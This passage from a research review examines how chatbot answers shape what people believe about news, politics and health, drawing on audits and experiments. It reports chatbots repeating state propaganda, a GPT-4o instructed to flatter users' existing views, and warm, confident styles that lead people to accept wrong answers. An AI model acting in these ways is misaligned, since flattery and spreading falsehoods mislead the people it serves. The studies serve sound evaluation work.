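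Google's point about context applies only to readers who open the links to reliable articles, and NPR found that AI summaries were less likely than chatbots to include useful cautions alongside a false account. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company. This fixes those examples but is little evidence of how the search engine will handle the next false story.

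The experiment scored only first answers. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually improve when he asks them to look again at the evidence and sources. Users who follow up this way might therefore get better answers than the results suggest.

### NewsGuard's repeated audits

NewsGuard has tested the leading chatbots on false claims in the news since 2024. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that they repeated a falsehood in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for January 2026.

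The rate may have risen between 2024 and 2025 partly because chatbots answered more questions and began searching the web, rather than because the models became worse at recognising falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that by 2025 the chatbots had added web search and answered every one of NewsGuard's prompts. They had previously declined some, which kept them from repeating falsehoods about breaking stories they refused to discuss. Web search improved some answers but also led chatbots to unreliable outlets, including Russian imitations of established publications.

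The later fall is also hard to interpret. Each round in 2026 used ten false claims then in the news, so a few easier claims could lower the rate even if the chatbots hadn't improved. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data on false claims, although this alone wouldn't explain changes between rounds.

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. Five were about Taiwan and five targeted the West, including claims about the war in Iran. The researchers asked every chatbot a neutral and a leading question about each falsehood, in both English and Mandarin. They also tried prompts designed to make the chatbots produce propaganda, but left these out of the main rates, shown in the table.

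| Responses that repeated a falsehood | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Claims targeting the West | 15% | 25% |
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| All claims | 24% | 33% |

The subject made a bigger difference than the language. In English, the chatbots repeated falsehoods about Taiwan more than twice as often as those targeting the West. Lin and Blachez think this is probably because few international outlets cover local news in Taiwan, so Chinese state media dominate the sources. A data void would produce this pattern, but with only five claims per subject, one especially difficult claim could account for much of the gap. The comparison between languages is less affected by this problem because it used the same claims in both.

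A chatbot's answer can depend on the language of the question. The researchers asked about a version of the Taiwanese petition story, in which millions of people had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. In English, Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of this. In Mandarin, it replied that they had signed, and cited China's state news agency, Xinhua. Copilot also repeated the claim, citing an English-language site called AmigoNews. The French government's agency for monitoring foreign interference had found that Chinese state media employees ran this site as part of a network of 13 fake news sites.

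The scores of individual chatbots deserve less weight because each one answered 20 ordinary questions per language. Meta AI, for example, gave two false answers in English and five in Mandarin, which raised its rate from 10% to 25%. ChatGPT had the lowest overall rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the test, had the highest, at 40%. NewsGuard lists the Gemini model as Gemini 2.0, which is older than the version that the broadcasters tested a year earlier. If that is correct, its result is weak evidence about the current Gemini.

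Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The study found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Like the broadcasters' 45%, this figure combines several kinds of fault. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. That figure is more useful for judging what voters might come to believe, but it doesn't show how many of the errors began as deliberate falsehoods.

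### Whether fact-checks fill the gap

Wack's research supports the data-void explanation. In a working paper that NPR describes, he found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If so, publishing a reliable page on the subject should reduce these errors.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* provides some evidence that fact-checks help chatbots reject planted falsehoods. The researchers asked four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations and collected 2,268 responses. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked a story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared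 with 76% when none had.

The 17-point difference may not all be due to the fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are already attracting attention, and ordinary news coverage is also more likely to contradict those stories. The researchers' exploratory analyses suggest that the fact-checks work through the models' training data. That would help with older stories, but a model can't have learned from an article published after its training ended.

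For a new story, the chatbot has to find the correction by searching. Searching helped only moderately in the PolitiFact tests, even though the fact-checks were already online (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*). The limited benefit of searching may also explain why Full Fact still got misinformation from some chatbots after publishing its corrections.

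The 3% rate of repeating fabrications is far below NewsGuard's 24% to 33%. The two tests used different stories, prompts and models, and NewsGuard included several less prominent chatbots and many leading questions. The results suggest that the rate depends heavily on which stories researchers choose and how they ask about them, and neither figure is a general rate for planted falsehoods.

### State media and the language of the question

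Governments can also influence a model without planting any particular story, by controlling much of what people publish in a language. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), first searching a widely used open training dataset for state-coordinated text. According to Lin and Blachez, almost a quarter of the material about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media.

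The researchers then took an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and trained it further on Chinese state-coordinated media. This made its answers about China's institutions and leaders more positive. To see whether commercial models behave as if they had learned from such media, the researchers asked them the same questions in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive.

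They also compared languages across 37 countries, according to UC San Diego. The less open a country's media, the more often answers in its own language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. The result for China is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the Chinese language. But this is a correlation, and countries with closed media may differ in other ways that affect what people write. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the explanation on its own. They rely on the studies together because the companies do not reveal enough about their training data for a direct test.

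The *Nature* study measured how favourable answers were, not whether they were false. An answer can flatter a government using only true statements, for instance by listing its successes and leaving out its failures. NewsGuard found a similar pattern in wording. Common Chinese propaganda phrases appeared in 18% of Mandarin responses and 7% of English ones. A reader might learn nothing false from a selective answer and still end up with a less accurate picture of the government. Fact-checks would do little about this, because there is no false claim to correct.

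For someone who reads only Mandarin, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a search that returns pages from the same state-dominated media. Chatbots could help here, because they can draw on sources in other languages. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. But a chatbot can also reject a claim in one language and repeat it in another, as Mistral's did with the petition. NPR compared chatbots with search engines only in English, so its favourable result for chatbots may not hold in languages where state media supply most of the sources.

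## Why people accept wrong answers and how seldom they check

A wrong answer changes a reader's beliefs only if the reader accepts it. In the opening formula, *a* is the chance that a reader accepts a right answer and *w* is the chance that the reader accepts a wrong one. Ideally, *a* would be high and *w* low. But readers usually can't tell whether an answer is right, so they judge it by qualities they can see, such as detail and a confident tone. Wrong answers can have these qualities too, so *a* and *w* tend to rise together.

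### What extra trust does to accuracy

Suppose a friendlier tone raises both *a* and *w* by the same amount, *d*. The formula then gives a simple result:

change in P(correct) = (q − b)d

Here *q* is the chance that the chatbot is right, and *b* is the chance that the reader is right after rejecting its answer. With the earlier invented values of 0.9 for *q* and 0.4 for *b*, raising *a* and *w* by ten percentage points raises readers' accuracy by five percentage points, although they accept one more wrong answer per hundred questions. For a reader whose *b* is higher than *q*, like the specialist in the earlier example, the same increase in *a* and *w* lowers accuracy.

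A feature that improves discernment would widen the gap between *a* and *w*. An experiment can detect this only if some of the answers are wrong, and some experiments on chatbots include no wrong answers.

### Length, detail and a confident tone

Conversation itself seems to make information more believable. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting its inaccuracies, when it came in a conversation rather than in static text like a Wikipedia article.

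In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

In one study, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' usual explanations therefore left out much of the available information about which answers were doubtful. Longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

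Steyvers and colleagues then looked at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with a doubtful answer. Participants were better at judging these answers, but their own answers did not improve. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so even when they recognised a doubtful answer they had little to replace it with. In the formula, lowering *w* helps little when *b* is low.

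*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses separately. Each of the 304 US participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each one. Low-detail responses contained one key fact and one citation, while high-detail responses had at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

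Participants moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. In the researchers' statistical model, extra detail added about 3.7 points. Detail and a neutral tone also made people more likely to change sides, but an emphatic tone had no clear advantage over a hedged one. Sounding very sure may put off people who already disagree.

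On the factual claims, the share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment shows that detail and tone can raise *a*, but it provides no evidence on *w* or discernment because the AI was always right on these claims, although participants didn't know that. Steyvers and colleagues' result for longer explanations makes it more plausible that an invented statistic would have been just as persuasive as a real one.

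### Confidence labels

If readers can't judge reliability from the text, a chatbot could display a separate confidence rating. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes chatbots. Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including a medical answer that gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

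Some screenshots had no indicator and some showed only source icons. The rest expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or the wording of the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so a high-confidence indicator raised perceived accuracy about as much as being right did. The indicator had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, which means it increased people's trust without helping them tell which answers were right.

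An accurate indicator could still help. If the two effects add together, indicators that were always correct would have widened the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 to 0.3 points, which is still small on a five-point scale. Indicators that were always wrong would have removed the gap. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how well the company can estimate its model's reliability.

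Users also need to know what a confidence indicator means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. For users like her, the indicator could reduce checking as well as increase trust.

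### Warm chatbots and trusting users

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether a warm style makes people accept more errors. The 199 participants used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. The warm answers were the neutral ones reworded, with the same content. Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

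When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants chose its answer. The researchers emphasise this result because the increase was not statistically significant when the chatbot was right, but the estimated effect there was almost as large and only narrowly missed significance. The simplest interpretation is that warmth raised *a* and *w* by similar amounts, increasing trust without changing discernment.

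Warmth had no clear effect on checking or on accuracy. People could agree with more wrong answers without becoming less accurate because each question had three wrong options, and some people who followed the warm chatbot would probably have chosen a different wrong option otherwise.

General trust in chatbots had a clearer effect. Participants with more trust were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, unsurprisingly, since the chatbot was right only half the time. The same trust would probably have helped with a more reliable chatbot. However, the researchers measured trust after the questions, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

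### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Most experiments make participants choose an answer, so they can't show whether a chatbot leads people who don't know the answer to believe a wrong one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that let people decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used got almost every question wrong.

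In one experiment, 812 people answered questions with or without access to AI advice. Half of them earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 38 |
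| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 74 |

When AI advice was available, almost nobody declined to answer. Without payments, participants with AI advice gave correct answers about a third as often as those without it, but were more than twice as confident. Many people who would otherwise have realized they didn't know the answer instead believed a wrong one with some confidence.

Because the advice was almost always wrong, *q* was close to zero and the formula reduces to *b*(1 − *w*). The results imply that *w* was roughly 0.6 without payments and below 0.5 with them. These rough estimates count people who never asked for advice as having rejected it. Payments seem to have helped partly because people asked the AI less often, on average for 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4.

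The advice had this effect even when people did not seek it out. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically, much like an AI summary above search results. Without payments, 1% of answers were refusals in the group that saw the advice, compared with 35% in the group that did not.

We can't infer much about ordinary use from the fall in accuracy, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People are also being reasonable when they stop saying "I don't know" because a reliable source has the answer. More worryingly, they stopped saying it just as readily when the source was unreliable and nothing in the answers showed this.

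### When chatbots check the news

An early experiment on fact-checking suggested that readers might be better off without a chatbot's help. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by people, and others saw or could choose to see fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

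ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, counted "unsure" as wrong and reported an accuracy of 52%.

Among participants who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the group without fact-checks. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the fact-checks made people worse at judging headlines overall. The harm was clearer for two kinds of verdict. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by about 9 points. Readers may have taken "unsure" as a sign that an implausible story could be true.

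Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it gave readers little reason to believe the others. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that readers prefer human fact-checkers.

Participants who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled them false. But the fact-checks may not have caused the difference, because people who already tended to believe a headline may have been more likely to choose to see its fact-check.

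A newer chatbot produced better results. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated their trust again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The researchers gave it either a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlook, with a matching set of news sources.

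After the conversations, participants trusted true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's politics differed from theirs. The difference in politics mattered only for true headlines that favoured the opposing side. A chatbot from that side raised trust in those headlines less than a moderate one did.

He and colleagues also found that wrong and inconclusive verdicts changed people's trust. This agrees with the earlier experiment and suggests that readers haven't become much better at rejecting bad fact-checks. The improvement since ChatGPT 3.5 may come mostly from a higher *q*, because a model with web access can confirm true stories that are too recent to be in an older model's training data. But the later study let people ask follow-up questions and measured trust rather than belief, so better verdicts may not explain the whole difference.

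### How often people open the sources

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users in May 2025. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time but not always, and only 14 people said they always did. The most common methods were looking up more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through to original news stories from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include everyone in the survey, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the figures don't show that chatbot users click through about a fifth as often as people who use search.

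About 44% of those users always or often click through, though the published figures are rounded, so the share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. The search and social media figures also need to be converted to shares of users. If half of all respondents used search engines for news, for example, 19% of the sample would be 38% of search users, which is similar to the rate for chatbots. The survey's headline figures show that chatbots send fewer people to news sites, but not that the average chatbot user checks less.

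Chatbot users who clicked through were less likely to want more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media) and more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. But people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, so they may check more than the average person who asks a chatbot about something else.

The Reuters Institute warns that, when asked how often they click, people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. *The Decision to Verify* avoided that problem by recording participants' browsing with an extension. In that study, 28% of participants opened no other source for any of the six questions, and about 37% opened none on a typical question. Participants probably checked more than people usually do, because the experiment paid for correct answers and put a web search button beside each question.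 They also knew that the extension was recording them, and people who agree to install one may not be typical.

The participants who did check rarely used the chatbot's links, which accounted for only 1% of the pages they visited, not counting AI sources. Most seem to have started a new search instead. A citation may therefore make an answer look better supported without leading many people to read the cited page. If so, faulty citations like those in the broadcasters' study would often go unnoticed.

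Whether the chatbot's answer was right also made no detectable difference to whether participants checked it. Checking depended mostly on the person. For every question, 82 participants opened a non-AI page, while 63 never opened one. Checking can lower *w* a lot only if people check the wrong answers and then find better ones.

Even then, more reading didn't reliably help. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, perhaps because they stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. Web sources also conflicted on these questions. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but each participant did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools. The participants who tended to use them may have been better at finding answers anyway.

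Searching online can strengthen a false belief. *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments in which people who searched to evaluate false or misleading articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

### Rejecting right answers

People can also trust chatbots too little, and when a chatbot is reliable, this lowers accuracy more than trusting it too much. In the opening example, where most answers are right, a ten-point fall in *a* lowers accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while a ten-point rise in *w* lowers it by 0.4.

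In *The Decision to Verify*, participants often rejected the chatbot's answer because they thought the question was too hard for it. This improved their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong but reduced it when the chatbot was right. These participants were slightly less accurate overall, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem on difficult multiple-choice questions. Participants chose a different answer from the model's in 18% of cases. The model was less accurate than usual in those cases, so participants had some ability to spot doubtful answers, but they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

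Some people who seem to reject an AI's answer have misunderstood it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, which covered both facts and opinions, people moved away from the AI's position in 19% of trials. In about 10% of trials, they misread which side the AI was on. When the researchers went by what participants thought the AI had said, participants moved away from it in 12% of trials. The true rate of rejection may be a little higher, because the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. The AI was always right about those claims, so these people had probably ignored or rejected many of its answers.

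Hedged responses made participants move away from the AI's position more often, in about 23% of trials compared with under 18% for the other two tones. A chatbot that hedges every answer would therefore lower both *a* and *w*, and could leave its users less accurate than one that never hedges. Hedging helps only if the chatbot does it mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Distrust may also stop people from asking chatbots at all. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who used AI chatbots trusted the news they provided, compared with 17% of those who did not. The survey can't show whether distrust keeps people away or using chatbots builds trust. If distrust does keep people away, its effect on the accuracy of their beliefs depends on whether their usual sources give better answers than a chatbot would.

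## Experiments comparing what people know after using chatbots and other sources

Since 2024, several teams have run experiments comparing what people know after using a chatbot and after using another source. Most of the experiments used models that companies have since replaced.

### Political facts: chatbots against search engines

The most direct comparison on political facts is the main trial by Luettgau and colleagues. They recruited 1,147 UK residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person researched two topics chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Participants rated statements on all four topics before and after the research, so the two topics each person didn't research showed how much ratings change without it.

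Researching the two topics made people better at telling true statements from false ones. The estimated improvement in discernment was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search engines was only 0.02. These numbers come from a statistical model of the odds of giving a higher rating on a seven-point scale, in which 0.26 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.3. On the scale itself, the average changes the researchers report were all below 0.2 points, so neither tool changed beliefs very much. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes to research both topics, and search users took 20.

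The paper's abstract states that chatbots increase political knowledge "to the same extent" as searching, which is stronger than the result supports. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The 95% interval for the difference between the tools runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Because this interval contains the whole negligible range, the researchers count it as support for their conclusion. But two treatments usually count as equivalent only if the whole interval fits inside that range. A tiny study could easily meet the researchers' standard while showing almost nothing, because its interval would be very wide.

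The trial found no statistically significant difference between chatbots and search engines, but it did not establish that they are equivalent. The interval runs from chatbots doing worse than search by about a third of the average benefit of doing research to chatbots doing better by about half of that benefit. This is good evidence that using a chatbot does not cancel the benefit of looking something up, but a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

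The trial also tested people on four long-running issues right after a short session, and it did not include the newer chatbots that search the web. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", but warned that models change with each release.

### Flattering and persuasive instructions

In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o less trustworthy. They told one version to support whatever the user already believed about an issue, and another to argue for a randomly chosen side, which matched the user's view half the time. They compared both with GPT-4o without special instructions.

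The estimated effect of the special instructions on discernment was small, at 0.03. The interval, from −0.06 to 0.12, is again too wide to rule out a meaningful effect.

This result is less surprising given that the instructions concerned opinions and the test concerned facts. A chatbot can use accurate figures to argue for lower immigration, which can strengthen a user's opinion without giving them new false beliefs. The trial is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that are told to deceive users or that agree with users' factual mistakes. It also didn't compare the flattering and persuasive versions directly with a search engine.

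### A chatbot that answers from an official guide

Chatbots did much better when they worked from a reliable document and people needed details from it. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested 1,463 California voters in October 2024, shortly before votes on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half could question a GPT-4o mini chatbot that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide. The other half had the relevant part of the guide as a web page. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about one of the proposals with their source open, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

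On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, voters with the web page were right 76% of the time. The chatbot raised this by 13.7 percentage points, cutting the error rate by more than half, and reduced the time per question by about seven seconds. On basic questions, which the first page or two of the guide answered, the chatbot made no difference to accuracy and slowed people down slightly. Both groups had access to the same information, so the chatbot probably helped mainly by finding the right passage.

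Overconfidence, which Ash and colleagues define as high certainty about a wrong answer, also fell by about half on the in-depth questions. This drop of 13.6 points almost exactly matched the drop in the error rate, so chatbot users may have had fewer wrong answers to be sure about, without becoming better at recognising their mistakes.

The chatbot also seemed to make people more curious. At the end of the survey, about 12% of chatbot users opened information on the other proposals, compared with 7% of guide users. Chatbot users also spent 80% longer looking for answers to questions they had written themselves, although they were no more likely to say they had found answers.

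The main weakness is that the quiz was open-book, so it measured how well people could look things up rather than what they had learned. The chatbot also had an accurate source for every question, whereas someone who asks a general chatbot about a local tax proposal may get an answer from a campaign group's website or an old news story.

### News selected by GPT-4o

*BallotBot* gave both groups the same material, but a chatbot that searches the news also affects which articles people see. *The News with ChatGPT* reports an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India that varied both the articles and the format. Participants received political news found by either a GPT-4o search system or Google News, and either read it as a list or discussed it with a chatbot that ran on a different model, Llama 3.1.

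According to the abstract of Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, people who received GPT-4o's news reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly if they used the chatbot. The supplement shows that, compared with reading a Google News list, discussing GPT-4o's articles with the chatbot raised the knowledge score by about 0.4 standard deviations and lowered the discernment score by about 0.2.

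Little of the apparent fall in discernment seems to come from the conversation. People who read GPT-4o's articles as a plain list scored 0.15 lower than people who read the Google News list, and the chatbot lowered the score by another 0.05. With Google's articles, the chatbot lowered discernment by 0.06. Both chatbot effects are small enough to be due to chance. The choice of articles is a more plausible cause, since the same project audited 592,008 articles and found that GPT-4o's search returned less relevant and more controversial material than Google News.

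It isn't even clear whether discernment fell or rose. One table in the supplement labels the outcome "susceptibility" to misinformation, which would make a lower score an improvement. The abstract also reports that discernment fell more among participants who were not men. The scores in the supplement match that gender result only if they measure susceptibility, but then the overall result is the opposite of the one reported. If they measure discernment, the fall was among men instead. The analysis may have changed between versions of the paper, but until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that chatbots reduce discernment.

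Another problem is that about 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or doctorate, so their results may be a poor guide to how most people in India would respond.

### Shallower knowledge

People can get the facts right and still understand a subject poorly. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers assigned more than 10,000 people to use either ChatGPT or Google to research practical subjects, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. Participants then wrote advice for a friend and rated how much they had learned.

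Participants who had used ChatGPT reported shallower knowledge and wrote less informative advice. In some of the experiments, both groups received identical facts, so the difference can't have come only from the facts they were given. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more when they have to combine information from several pages themselves. Adding links to ChatGPT's answers did not help much, because only about one in four participants clicked on any.

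infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found the chatbot-based advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

These results don't show that chatbot users held more false beliefs, however, since shallow advice can still be correct. Participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice (PsyPost, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). Someone about to spend a weekend and a few hundred dollars on a garden might ask the chatbot more questions. But *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found a similar trade-off among students researching a scientific question. Chatbots reduced both their mental effort and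 the depth of their work.

A smaller study with a newer model found no such difference. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either GPT-5 mini or a search engine. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Chatbot users listed an average of 2.8 new arguments afterwards, and search users listed 2.6. The two groups justified their opinions about equally well, scoring 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4.

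The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The reported standard errors are consistent with a true difference of between about 0.4 fewer new arguments with the chatbot and 0.8 more. The researchers also counted arguments without checking whether they were accurate. Most participants already knew something about the debates. Chatbot users spent eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users, so the chatbot users may have needed more time to do equally well.

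### Medical decisions

The clearest bad result for chatbots comes from medicine, even though the models did very well when tested on their own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of patients with conditions ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to list the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

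The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when Bean and colleagues gave them the full descriptions, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The groups did about equally badly at choosing what to do. Across all groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

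The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer.

Audits can therefore give a wrong estimate of *q*, the chance that the source gives a right answer. An audit using complete descriptions would have put *q* at 0.95, but it was about 0.7 in real conversations. At most about half of the conversations with a right suggestion could have led the participant to a right answer.

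Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than the full lists.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice people got. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

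Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult. Developers who test medical chatbots only on simulated users could therefore badly overestimate how much the chatbots help real people.

The trial's main weakness is that participants read about invented patients. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one that asked better follow-up questions could avoid some of these failures. Still, the control group did the same artificial task and was better at naming conditions, though no better at deciding what to do. The trial therefore doesn't show that chatbots led people to make worse medical decisions.

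### What remains after a week or a month

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes. When researchers waited longer, the benefits of using a chatbot tended to disappear.

Ash and colleagues contacted the California voters again about a week later, and 1,169 of them answered three more questions without the guide or chatbot. The two groups scored about the same. They also gave equally good reasons for how they planned to vote, as graded by a language model. The 13.7-point advantage therefore came from finding answers rather than remembering them, so a voter who fills in a ballot with the chatbot open could still benefit from it.

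A fact-checking chatbot also had a short-lived effect. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on news photographs, including real pictures with false captions. After seeing false items, some participants got links to sources, some got a written explanation, and a control group got no help. Others talked to a chatbot based on Llama 3.1, which asked them about the picture, its source and the evidence before giving a verdict.

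Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group's discernment was about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the control group's. The written explanation and the links had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The difference between the chatbot and the written explanation could also be due to chance, so the chatbot may not have been better. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false items, and the links had about as much effect on this as the chatbot.

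A week later, without help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. Its initial gain was about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and it then lost about 0.10 points relative to the control group, which left the two roughly level. It is safer to conclude that the small gain did not last than that the chatbot made people worse at judging claims, as Jaidka and colleagues argue it may have done in India and Singapore. The overall decline narrowly missed statistical significance, and the evidence for harm came from a different analysis in each country.

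A correction can succeed without changing a person's broader belief. One participant accepted that a picture might be wrong but insisted that the underlying problem, the treatment of poor Indian workers, was still the same.

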